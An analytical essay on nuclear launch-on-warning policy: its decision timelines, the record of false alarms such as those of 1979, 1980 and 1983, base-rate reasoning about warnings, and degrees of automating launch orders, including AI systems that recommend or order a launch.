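# Launch on warning, automated launch orders and the in-flight destruction of nuclear missiles

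## What launch on warning is and how little time it leaves

Launch on warning is the practice of firing nuclear missiles after sensors indicate an enemy attack and before any enemy warhead has exploded. The United States has had it as an option in its war plan since 1979, Russia probably has it too, and China is building the sensors and silos for it. The purpose is to get missiles out of fixed underground silos before incoming warheads can destroy them. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from one continent to another, so a government has less time than that to detect the attack, judge whether it is real, choose a response and launch missiles it cannot call back.

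### Missiles, sensors and the chain of command

A ballistic missile burns its engines only at the start of its flight. This boost phase lasts four to seven minutes, according to Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*. Bruce Blair was a launch officer for the US Minuteman missile in the early 1970s and later became a well-informed critic of launch on warning. During midcourse, the longest phase, the warheads coast through space. In the last phase, re-entry, they fall through the atmosphere to their targets. Many missiles carry several warheads and release each one towards a different target.

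Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are launched from land, mostly from silos or heavy trucks. A silo is hard to destroy but cannot move. Submarines carry the other main class of long-range missile. A submarine at sea is hard to find, so its missiles can be held until after an attack. It can also move close to an enemy coast, which cuts the flight time to a few minutes.

Early warning comes from satellites, radars and the command centres that interpret their data. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study for the US Congress of where to put a new ICBM, describes what each sensor can contribute. Satellites detect the infrared glow of the boosters almost at once. Analysts can use it to count the launches, identify the types of missile and roughly locate the launch sites. A few minutes later they can tell which broad region is the target. Radars near the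 United States don't detect the warheads until about fifteen minutes after launch, but they allow a much better prediction of where each one will land.

The US military looks for confirmation from both kinds of sensor, which it calls "dual phenomenology", because a fault in one is unlikely to produce the same false picture in the other. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, traced the procedure through a 2011 US military instruction, parts of which newer rules may have replaced. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, assesses whether North America is under attack. The instruction acknowledges that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

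Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures, computers and communications through which leaders order the use of nuclear weapons or prevent it. In the United States, only the president can order a launch. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the launch procedure in a Minuteman control centre. Two officers had to check a coded message, take two keys from a locked safe and turn them in unison at switches twelve feet apart, so that neither could launch alone. A second "vote" had to come from another control centre or from an aircraft.

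Many nuclear weapons also have a permissive action link (PAL), a lock that keeps the weapon unusable until the proper authority supplies a code. According to Blair, US missile crews receive the unlock codes with the launch order. The keys, votes and codes are all checks made before the missile launches.

### Striking first, launching on warning and riding out

Planners distinguish two kinds of warning. Strategic warning is intelligence that an enemy is preparing to attack, such as signs that it is dispersing its forces. Tactical warning is sensor data showing that an attack is on its way. A state that pre-empts strikes on strategic warning, before the enemy has fired. A state that launches on warning waits for tactical warning. A state that rides out an attack waits until enemy warheads have exploded, then retaliates with whatever forces survive.

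US officials usually say "launch under attack", which has caused confusion because it sounds like retaliation after the first explosions. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's dictionary entry from the late 1970s describes a launch after tactical warning and "prior to first impact", which is the same as launch on warning. Phillips, in *No Launch on Warning*, complains that military spokesmen have at times denied having one policy while admitting to the other, as if the two differed. Historians have also misused the term. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, a collection of declassified US papers, applied it to a posture that required confirmed nuclear explosions. Some commanders drew a finer distinction, using "launch under attack" to mean holding fire until the attack was confirmed, but the official definitions never required a detonation.

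### Why vulnerable silos led to the posture

The idea of launch on warning is nearly as old as the ICBM. In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to President Eisenhower, pointed out that infrared sensors might give enough notice to fire US missiles before Soviet ones destroyed them. The hardware was then too slow. Burr notes that the first liquid-fuelled ICBMs needed up to fifteen minutes to launch, and the first warning radars gave only about fifteen minutes' notice. The solid-fuelled Minuteman, which entered service in 1962, could launch in seconds. Warning satellites followed in the early 1970s and extended the notice to nearly the whole flight of a Soviet missile.

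Senior officials still resisted the idea, mainly because a false alarm could start a war. In 1960 the National Security Council's planning board doubted that US doctrine would permit the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on sensor data alone. Commanders could launch bombers on warning and then recall them. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's secretary of defense, reportedly told an Air Force general in a fury that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it had to buy 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived.

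This resistance weakened as missiles began to carry many accurate warheads, which gave the attacker an advantage. An attacker with single-warhead missiles has to use at least one for each silo and ends up no better off, but one missile with many accurate warheads can threaten several silos. In one scenario in *MX Missile Basing*, fifty Soviet SS-18 missiles carrying about 500 warheads attack half of the US ICBM force. By 1971 Henry Kissinger's defence review committee broadly agreed that the Soviet Union could acquire the means to destroy the Minutemen in their silos. The Pentagon expected the threat by the middle of the decade, and the intelligence agencies expected it later. How many silos would have survived is still disputed, but the fear of losing them drove policy.

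Paul Nitze, a veteran of US nuclear strategy, listed the possible responses to the threat to land-based missiles in 1970: acquire a first-strike capability, launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and move to sea. He thought launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but thought Washington might be forced into it. Harold Brown, a physicist then on the US arms-control delegation, was more favourable. He argued that if Soviet planners had to allow for a launch on unambiguous warning, an attack on the silos would look risky and unattractive because their warheads might hit empty silos.

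The case for the option therefore rested mostly on deterrence, and it did not require anyone to want to use it. Analysts in a 1978 Pentagon study accepted that a credible ability to launch in time might deter the Soviet Union, but rejected it as a way of keeping the missile force effective. The president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, they wrote, but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

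Brown had by then become secretary of defense, and the option went ahead. According to the National Security Archive (2019), which published these papers, it entered the US war plan on 1 October 1979. At first it covered only Minuteman missiles. William Odom, a military aide in the White House, urged its removal that autumn, arguing that the warning systems were not good enough and that many of the targets were Soviet silos that would already be empty. The option stayed, and in the 1980s planners extended it to bombers and submarines. Under President Reagan's directive on nuclear policy, the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but would leave Soviet planners unsure what it would do.

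Another argument for launch on warning was that it was expected to cost less than the alternatives. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the sensors and communications for a dependable system would cost billions of dollars, while hiding new missiles in the desert or putting them on aircraft would cost tens of billions.

### The clock

A Soviet ICBM needed about half an hour to reach the silo fields of the central United States, but the president would have had much less time to decide whether to launch. The launch message had to reach the silos a few minutes before the first warhead so that crews could decode and authenticate it and the missiles, leaving one after another, could all get clear of the explosions. Sensors also needed time at the start to gather data on the attack. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the president would have at most twenty minutes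 to decide, and in practice less than fifteen. By the time radars and other midcourse sensors had predicted the points of impact, five to ten minutes would remain.

That study described a system the United States might build for its new missile, not the one then in service. Blair reconstructed the actual US process for responding to a Russian attack as of 2019, and his timeline is close to the study's.

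| Minutes after enemy launch | Office of Technology Assessment, hypothetical system | Blair, US process in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Satellites detect the launches; command posts learn their number and type | Satellite detects the missile's plume |
| 4–5 | Satellite data show the region under attack | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 9–10 | President is in contact with the command posts | Head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
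| 10–15 | Radars, aircraft and a rocket-borne sensor predict the points of impact (minute 15) | Radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; warning teams confirm the attack |
| 17–20 | President orders or declines a launch (minute 20) | President decides (minute 17); the order goes out (18–20) |
| 20–27 | US missiles leave their silos | Crews authenticate the order (20–22); ICBMs fire (22–27) |
| 27–30 | Soviet warheads strike (minute 30) | First Russian warheads explode |

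According to Blair's figures, the president has about seven minutes between the end of the briefing and the decision. Radar confirmation arrives between minute ten and minute fifteen, so the president may have as little as two minutes left to decide once it comes. The briefing lasts about a minute and covers the threat, the possible responses and the likely number of civilian deaths in Russia. The secretary of defense and other advisers take part if they get on the line in time, but some have failed to do so in real alerts and exercises. The ICBMs then take five minutes to launch, so the last may be leaving its silo just as the first Russian warhead explodes.

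Missiles launched from submarines leave even less time. In 1981 a missile from a submarine near the US coast could reach coastal targets such as Washington in five to ten minutes and the interior in eight to fifteen. The Office of Technology Assessment assumed that such missiles were too inaccurate and too few to be the main threat to silos, but command posts, communications and the president were much softer targets. On Blair's timeline, a warhead could hit Washington before the president's briefing was over. A 1981 Pentagon report found that, in one scenario, the attacks on US command systems would come 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface. No combination of equipment and procedure was fast enough to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order in that time.

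The study listed three remaining choices for an attack that begins with Washington. The United States could accept that launch on warning would fail in this one case and rely on submarines and bombers. The president could pass the authority to launch to the crews of airborne command posts. Or the president could choose responses in advance. Unless someone in authority intervened, those crews would carry them out, or engineers could even wire the missile force to do so automatically. Automation is discussed only because time is so short.

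In Blair's reconstruction, the US missiles hit their targets fifty to sixty minutes after the first Russian launch. If the warning was false, the absence of explosions would make that clear by about minute thirty, when the US missiles would still be at least twenty minutes from their targets.

### Which states have the option now

The evidence is best for the United States. The option entered the US war plan in 1979, and later presidents kept it, including George W. Bush and Barack Obama, who had both spoken against it. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) treats it as current practice in both the United States and Russia to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor before launching a retaliatory strike. The Pentagon is now revising its guidance on nuclear use. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New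 Guidance* (2026), the revision will favour limited and tactical options and may put less weight on destroying enemy nuclear forces. That change alone would not end launch on warning, because its purpose is to save US missiles from destruction.

Russia's position is less certain. By the late 1970s US intelligence believed that as much as 70 percent of the Soviet ICBM force could launch in about three minutes. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian planning as the warning systems improved, and the National Security Archive reads remarks by Vladimir Putin in October 2018 as strong evidence for such a posture. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has questioned this and holds that the Soviet Union did not have a launch-on-warning posture. Launch speed does not settle the matter, because some Soviet missiles could also ride out a nuclear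 strike and fire within three minutes of it. Russia very probably has the ability to launch on warning, but it is harder to say whether it plans to rely on doing so.

China's position is changing. In its annual report of December 2025, the Pentagon said China was pursuing an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which it likened to launch on warning. According to Korda, Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, a command centre receives the alert within three to four minutes, and large radars can probably corroborate it. The Pentagon also believes that China has loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuelled missiles "very likely intended" for this role, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists has not found enough evidence in commercial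 satellite images to corroborate the number.

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, put the Chinese stockpile at about 600 warheads, but Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, argues that the sensors and the command chain reveal more about the change in doctrine than the warhead count does. According to the Pentagon report, as quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, China "probably made progress" in 2024 and will likely keep refining the capability and training with it through the decade.

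Phillips argued that launch on warning matters only between adversaries with arsenals large enough that one might consider disarming the other. He added that states with smaller arsenals, which still included China when he wrote, were not thought to have adopted the policy.

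## How launch on warning changes what a safety system must do

A nuclear missile can be launched wrongly in three ways. In an accidental launch, a fault fires the missile without any order. In an unauthorised launch, someone without authority fires it. In a mistaken launch, the person with authority gives a proper order because of false information. Codes, keys and two-person rules protect against accidents and unauthorised acts, but not against mistaken orders. In a country that launches on warning, a false sensor report can be enough to cause such an order.

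Official US language has been slow to reflect the difference. In its 2002 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised safeguards against "accidental and unauthorized launch". The 2022 review added "misinformed". Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp, nuclear specialists at MIT, quote both passages in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* and call such assurances naive about how complex systems fail.

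### What the locks stop

Montoya and Kemp describe an incident on 10 January 1984, when a US control centre received a message that a Minuteman III with three warheads was entering its launch sequence by itself. The cause was a fault in the missile's guidance computer. Security forces rushed to the silo and parked a truck on the lid. The officer in charge later denied that there had been a real risk of launch. But parking a truck on the lid was an established procedure, so the Air Force had evidently thought the risk worth planning for.

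The main safeguards against unauthorised launch are the two-officer rule, the second "vote" from another control centre and the permissive action link. They make it hard for a rogue crew to act alone, but are weaker against someone higher up who has the codes. Blair (2020) writes in *Loose cannons* that the codes that make a launch order valid have always been in military hands, not the president's. During the Cold War the military distributed them widely so that somebody could retaliate if an attack destroyed Washington. A missile crew could not have told whether the president had really authorised an order. Blair also knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

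A mistaken launch passes every one of these checks, because they establish that the order is genuine but don't test whether the attack is real. Suppose the president believes a false warning and orders a launch. The Pentagon's war room confirms the president's identity, then sends out an order containing the authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles. The crews find that the codes match their own. Two officers turn their keys, and a second pair elsewhere does the same.

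A state that rides out an attack before retaliating can find out whether a warning is false by waiting. If it is false, no warheads explode, and the alarm is over within half an hour. Leaders could still misjudge who had attacked them, but they could not retaliate against an attack that never happened. A state that launches on warning cannot wait, so its safety system has to establish that the warning is true as well as that the launch order is valid. To check the warning, it has to rely on sensors, computers and the people who interpret their data, within the few minutes the president has to decide.

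### Never and always

The people who design and operate nuclear weapons must ensure that a weapon never fires without a proper order and always fires when given one. These demands conflict because each added lock can jam, and each additional person whose approval is required may be out of reach.

Under pressure, officials tend to put readiness ahead of safety. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Air Force rushed its first Minuteman missiles into silos in Montana. The secretary of the Air Force assured President Kennedy that, because of safety precautions, the missiles would take hours to launch. According to the National Security Archive, they could have been launched immediately, because the military and its contractors had improvised their own procedures. Blair writes that, more recently, officials have waived the requirement for bug-free command and warning software so that the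 president can have prompt launch options.

An extra hour of checking does little harm when the missiles can wait, as they can in submarines at sea. With launch on warning, a check that takes ten minutes too long has the same effect as a refusal to launch, because the silos may already have been destroyed. Designers therefore have to choose between fast checks and thorough ones.

The same conflict arises in setting the sensors' sensitivity, because other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off an infrared glow similar to a missile's. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), explains that a system sensitive enough to catch every launch also picks up many things that are not launches, while reducing its sensitivity risks missing a real attack. The senators called the balance "a continuing problem".

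Only more evidence, such as a second satellite pass, a radar track or a telephone call to Moscow, makes leaders less likely both to believe a false alarm and to dismiss a real attack. But gathering evidence takes time. When time runs out, leaders can only choose how much evidence to require before launching, and any choice that makes one error less likely makes the other more likely.

The Office of Technology Assessment reached much the same conclusion in 1981. Its analysts thought engineers could make purely electronic errors as rare as they liked, but that beyond some point, reducing the risk of a false launch could raise the risk of failing to launch in a real attack. Both kinds of error, they wrote, would always be possible. They were most worried about people and machines failing together. Electronic faults tend to be random, and random data rarely look like a plausible Soviet attack.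 But people make errors that have a structure, such as loading a simulated attack into the wrong computer, and a machine has little ability to detect them. The analysts saw no way to put an upper limit on the probability of such an error.

Earlier researchers had been more confident. In a 1970s study for the US government, analysts at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas called the chance of matching false alarms from two different kinds of sensor "infinitesimal". That would be right if the errors were independent. If each system has one false alarm a year, lasting five minutes, the two will overlap by chance about once in 50,000 years. But the calculation doesn't apply to a common-cause failure, in which one fault corrupts the data from both systems.

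### How often a surviving alarm would be genuine

Even a very reliable warning system can produce alarms that are mostly false if real attacks are rarer than its errors. The following example uses invented numbers because nobody knows the true ones.

Suppose real attacks come once every thousand years on average, and the system detects 99 percent of them. Suppose also that false alarms that pass every check come once every hundred years on average. Over 100,000 years, the system would detect 99 of 100 real attacks and produce 1,000 such false alarms. Of the 1,099 alarms that reached the president looking genuine, only 99, or about 9 percent, would be real.

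The chance that a surviving alarm is genuine is *ad* / (*ad* + *f*), where *a* is the yearly rate of attacks, *d* is the share of attacks detected, and *f* is the yearly rate of surviving false alarms. The table changes one input at a time.

| Attacks per year | Share detected | Surviving false alarms per year | Chance that the alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.01 | 9% |
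| 0.001 | 50% | 0.01 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 0.0001 | 91% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.01 | 50% |

The president's confidence that an alarm is genuine depends mainly on how common attacks are compared with false alarms that get past the system's checks. Better detection of real attacks hardly raises it. If attacks came once in a thousand years on average, the president could be 99 percent sure that an alarm was genuine only if the system let through no more than one false alarm in 100,000 years, a rate that no one could verify from experience.

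How sure the president needs to be that a warning is true depends on how much worse it would be to start a nuclear war by mistake than to lose the silo-based missiles. If the warning has a 9 percent chance of being true, launching makes sense only if saving the missiles is worth at least ten times as much as avoiding a mistaken war. Even at 99 percent, a president who thought the mistaken war more than 99 times worse than losing the missiles should wait.

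A crisis makes an attack more likely, which changes the calculation. Suppose leaders believe there is a 1 percent chance of attack in the coming week. At the old rate, a surviving false alarm would occur in only one week out of 5,200. If an alarm came that week, they would be right, on those figures, to think it 98 percent likely to be real.

But that confidence depends on their estimate of the danger, which is a guess about an opponent's intentions. If the true chance of attack that week was one in 10,000, the same alarm would have only a 34 percent chance of being genuine, and the screens would look the same. A crisis may also make false alarms more common, because forces move and operators reposition and reconfigure their sensors, which Hart and Goldwater list as a routine source of unusual readings. If the false-alarm rate rose tenfold, the chance that the alarm was genuine would fall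 from 34 percent to about 5 percent.

The calculation shows that alarms are most believable in a crisis, when a mistaken belief is also most dangerous. It doesn't show that every alarm should be ignored. Virginia Schaefer gives an example of the danger in *‘Launch On Warning’* (1981), an essay opposing the policy. In 1975 something dazzled a US warning satellite over Siberia, and the military readily assumed that the Soviet Union had used a secret weapon against it. Observers waited, and the cause turned out to be a burning gas pipeline. Schaefer feared that the same event might have started a war in a tense period.

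### The record of false alarms

Most false alarms are minor. Senators Hart and Goldwater counted the telephone conferences that US command posts held to assess warning data. In 1979 the posts held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 and 69. The Center for Defense Information, cited in *Let's go No-LOW*, counted 20,784 false indications from 1977 to 1984, of which more than 5 percent needed a second look. That is close to the proportion of possible threats in the senators' 1979 figures.

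If the NORAD commander thinks a threat is possible, the next step is a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers. There were four in 1979 and the first half of 1980. The last step is a missile attack conference, which includes the president. By October 1980, nobody had called one for a real alarm.

Some false alarms begin when a sensor detects something real and the system or its operators misread it. In October 1960 a new warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the US west coast detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, the White House military aide, was called about it at four in the morning. In a memo quoted in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he described wondering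 "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that the projected path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

In the best-known case, on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre near Moscow that monitored a new satellite warning system. His job was to advise his superiors, and he could not have launched anything himself. Relations with the United States were very bad, and Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more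 than five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system. He later said he had never been certain he was right. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, but it was too early for them to do so. The satellites had probably registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket plumes.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a large rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but its early flight resembled that of a missile launched from a US submarine. Although Norway had announced the launch in advance, the notice had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable link to the command system, for the first time. The alarm ended when the rocket proved to be heading away from Russia. Specialists disagree about how close Russian leaders came to considering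 a launch. A second kind of sensor would not have corrected the error, because the rocket was real. Montoya and Kemp point out more generally that neither satellites nor radars can show whether a missile is carrying an armed warhead.

In other cases the sensors worked, but something later in the system corrupted the data. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. Software that simulated such an attack had got into the live warning system, and NORAD could never reproduce the exact failure. It had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request was refused for lack of funds.

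This was the kind of structured error that the Office of Technology Assessment described two years later. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the display showed a recognisable plan of attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. The same false data appeared at several command posts, so it didn't look like a local fault, and comparing screens gave no protection. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, without the president. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), satellite data had not confirmed the attack after six minutes.

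The alarm of 3 June 1980 was less convincing. At 2:26 a.m. the SAC display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. Bomber crews started their engines. The SAC screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles.

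The fault was in a 46-cent chip in a NORAD communications device. To keep its lines open, NORAD sent the other command posts a constant stream of test messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD had no display of what it was sending. Three days later, its engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. They reproduced the false warning, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

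Officers had spotted the error within minutes because the sensors themselves showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Hart and Goldwater were more troubled by the confusion that followed. They wondered whether the same staff could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. Failing to respond to a true warning would have been the opposite error.

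NORAD then changed the test messages so they no longer looked like an attack. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they were to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers. These repairs were sensible, but they addressed faults that had already appeared.

### Odom's objection

All of these US alarms except the 1960 one came after the launch-under-attack option entered the war plan. A few weeks before the November alarm, Odom addressed the memorandum against that option to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. Its main objection was that US warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish whether the missile force was really under attack.

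Odom also thought the option would do little good even if the warning was true. Besides wasting missiles on empty silos, the strike could provoke a major Soviet response. If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, the explosions from the first wave could destroy many of the warheads in the second. The National Security Archive thinks the memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski.

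The November alarm only partly supported Odom's case. It showed that the warning system could falsely indicate a full-scale attack, but also that the satellites and radars could help expose the error, because they had detected no launches.

### The reply that the checks worked

Defenders of the system can point out that people caught the error every time. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980. The electronics had produced false data, but "the human part correctly evaluated it", so the system as a whole had worked. Sending crews to their bombers was a prudent precaution and easy to reverse. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter to expect more false alarms but assured him that human safeguards left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M.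 Phone Call* (2012). A supporter of the ICBM force writes in Warrior Maven that in nearly forty years of nuclear seminars he has met nobody who knows of a threat conference that asked a president to consider using nuclear weapons.

No known false alarm has produced a launch order, and most were over before they got near the president. This record is a strong argument against the claim that the world was seconds from war in 1979 or 1980, but a weaker guarantee for the future.

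One reason is that the checks sometimes took too long. Blair writes that in the two most frightening US episodes, the warning crews took eight minutes to cancel the alarm instead of the three allowed, and were fired for it. The president's briefing begins at about minute nine on Blair's timeline. Accounts of the November 1979 alarm also conflict. NORAD officers told Senator Hart they had thought the alarm very probably false almost from the start, but a document published by the National Security Archive shows that eight minutes into the alarm, NORAD had concluded that an "attack was underway".

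Brzezinski also nearly woke the president. According to his colleague Robert Gates, Odom called Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to June 1980.

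Favourable conditions also helped the checks work, because no one was expecting an attack when the US alarms came. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied the alarms, argued that officers might have reacted more drastically if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if political tension had been higher. Precautions can also alarm the other side. After the June alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers who saw US forces going on alert might raise their own alert. A US defence official could only say they hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

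The clean record is also too short to settle the question. The United States has had the launch-under-attack option for 47 years, and no known false alarm has survived every check. But if such alarms came once a century, as in the invented example, the chance of seeing none in 47 years would still be better than 60 percent. The record rules out a system that fails every few years, but it can't distinguish one that fails once a century from one that fails once in ten thousand years.

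The final check, the president's judgement, has hardly been tested. Blair writes that George W. Bush and Barack Obama were told of ambiguous missile launches as they happened, but does not suggest that either was asked to order a response. The other evidence comes from exercises. In October 1977 Carter joined a drill that simulated a surprise attack, and documents published by the National Security Archive (2024) suggest that he may have authorised a retaliatory launch. A retired general told Blair about another exercise, in which Carter angrily ordered a massive strike in response to a limited Soviet one. Exercises like these test whether a president will respond to an attack that the scenario treats as real, so they give little practice in doubting the warning.

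## What it means for an automated system to order a launch

In a launch decision, a machine can detect an attack, recommend a response, launch unless a human stops it, or launch on its own. An automated launch order is one that a machine issues under rules or a model fixed in advance, with no human decision on the particular case. The machine could be an AI system, but a simple circuit connected to the warning sensors would be enough.

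### Four degrees of automation

Officials usually discuss the subject in terms of a human "in the loop", a phrase that comes from conventional weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the Pentagon's 2012 definition is that a human is in the loop if an operator has to select the targets and authorise the attack. A human is "on the loop" if the weapon can attack without approval but the operator can stop it. These definitions don't cover a machine that only gives advice. For a nuclear launch, a more useful question is what happens if the human does nothing.

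| Degree | What the machine does | What the human does | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects | Reports launches and tracks missiles | Judges whether the attack is real and chooses a response | No launch |
| Recommends | Also assesses the attack and proposes a response | Approves or rejects the proposal | No launch |
| Launches unless vetoed | Issues the order after a set delay | Can cancel the order in time | Launch |
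| Launches alone | Issues the order | Wrote the rules and switched the system on beforehand | Launch |

Machines have done the first job for decades. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the US technology for detecting and tracking possible launches as semi-automated. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission of interpreting "vast data streams", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). This statement leaves open whether any of the analysis would reach the president as a recommendation.

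Detecting an attack and recommending a response are hard to separate in practice. A warning system reports some infrared flashes and filters out others, so whoever set its threshold has already made part of the judgement.

### A president with two minutes and one recommendation

Suppose the United States has added an AI system to its warning chain. Radars confirm an attack at minute fifteen on Blair's timeline, and the president has to decide by minute seventeen.

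If the system only detects missiles, officers pass on its report and say how confident they are in it. They have watched the data since the first minutes and can tell the president that something looks wrong. Petrov did much the same in 1983, when his screens showed five launches and he reported a false alarm.

If the system recommends a launch, the president is told that the attack is real, with 97 percent confidence, and that one particular strike is the best response. The president cannot check the 97 percent in two minutes. Refusing means overruling a system that has already used all the sensor data, and if the refusal is wrong, the attack destroys the silos.

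A president's approval in these conditions may be only a formality. It is a decision only if it depends in some way on whether the attack is real. If the president would approve a launch as readily for a false alarm as for a real attack, the approval adds nothing to the system's assessment.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose again that 99 real attacks and 1,000 false alarms reach the president over 100,000 years, each with a recommendation to launch. If the president approves them all, 91 percent of the launches are mistakes. If the president rejects half of them at random, there are half as many launches, but 91 percent are still mistakes. Now suppose the president can tell real attacks from false alarms well enough to reject 90 percent of the false recommendations and approve 90 percent of the true ones. Mistaken launches fall from 1,000 to 100, and their share of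 all launches falls to 53 percent.

To do that, the president needs evidence that the machine has not already taken into account, perhaps from a call to Moscow or from an officer who knows that one of the satellites has been unreliable. Two minutes is little time for either. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) points out that leaders under stress are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. It also warns that commanders could end up choosing from a machine-generated list that omits options a person might have thought of.

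Much of this is true without AI, because the president's briefing is already so short. But human briefers can answer questions and show doubt, and officers in the chain noticed the errors in 1979 and 1980. A recommendation that went straight from the sensors to the president would bypass them.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggests that good AI tools could also give the president more time to decide by presenting the relevant information faster. That is plausible for the early part of the timeline, when people are interpreting satellite data and setting up conference calls. The tools would help less at the end, because software can't make the radars detect the warheads sooner.

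If the system launches unless the president vetoes the launch within two minutes, silence counts as consent, and so does any failure to get through. The system is built for an attack that destroys Washington and so removes the veto, but an ordinary communications fault would remove it too. A president who is on the line but stays silent may have agreed to the launch or may have frozen.

If the system launches on its own, the president no longer has two minutes to decide. People still make a decision, but they make it months or years earlier, when they write the rules or approve the model, and they can't know the circumstances in which it will apply.

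### The procedures listed in 1981

Interest in the last two degrees arose because a submarine attack could destroy Washington before the president could decide whether to launch. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment listed procedures for dealing with this problem. It called them "logical possibilities" and said it was not describing actual US procedures.

In the study's scenario, warheads hit Washington at about minute ten, the airborne command post loses contact with the president, and nobody can take over in time to launch the ICBMs. The simplest option was to let launch on warning fail in this case. Soviet leaders willing to destroy the US government would presumably intend total war, and US submarines and bombers would be enough to fight one. The United States could even announce that launch on warning was meant to deter only lesser attacks.

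Alternatively, the president could choose a response in advance for each pattern of warning data. The crews of airborne command posts would carry it out unless the president or a successor vetoed or changed it. The analysts considered the same arrangement for a crisis in which intelligence had given notice of an attack. To deal with a surprise attack, it would have to be in force every day.

The president could encrypt the instructions so that the crew did not know what attack they were ordering. The instructions could also set only the probability of each response, so that a spy who obtained them could not be sure what the US would do. The US response to a nuclear attack would then depend partly on a random draw, and the probabilities could change from day to day with the state of the world.

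The same set of responses could instead be "wired into" the missile force, with no crew involved. This is the clearest early description of an automated launch order in the US literature covered here, and it involves no AI. The version with a crew is not very different, because an officer who carries out a sealed instruction when the data match a pattern has made no judgement about the attack, although the officer can still refuse. The analysts were unsure whether the arrangement would delegate authority to the crew, since the crew might not know what the instructions were.

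The last possibility was for launch authority to pass to the crews of the surviving command posts. The president or a successor could override them if alive and in contact, and the analysts mentioned a suggestion that being able to disarm missiles in flight would allow more time for this. A human would decide whether to launch in the particular case, but it would probably be a military officer with a few minutes to decide. President Eisenhower had set a precedent by giving some senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington.

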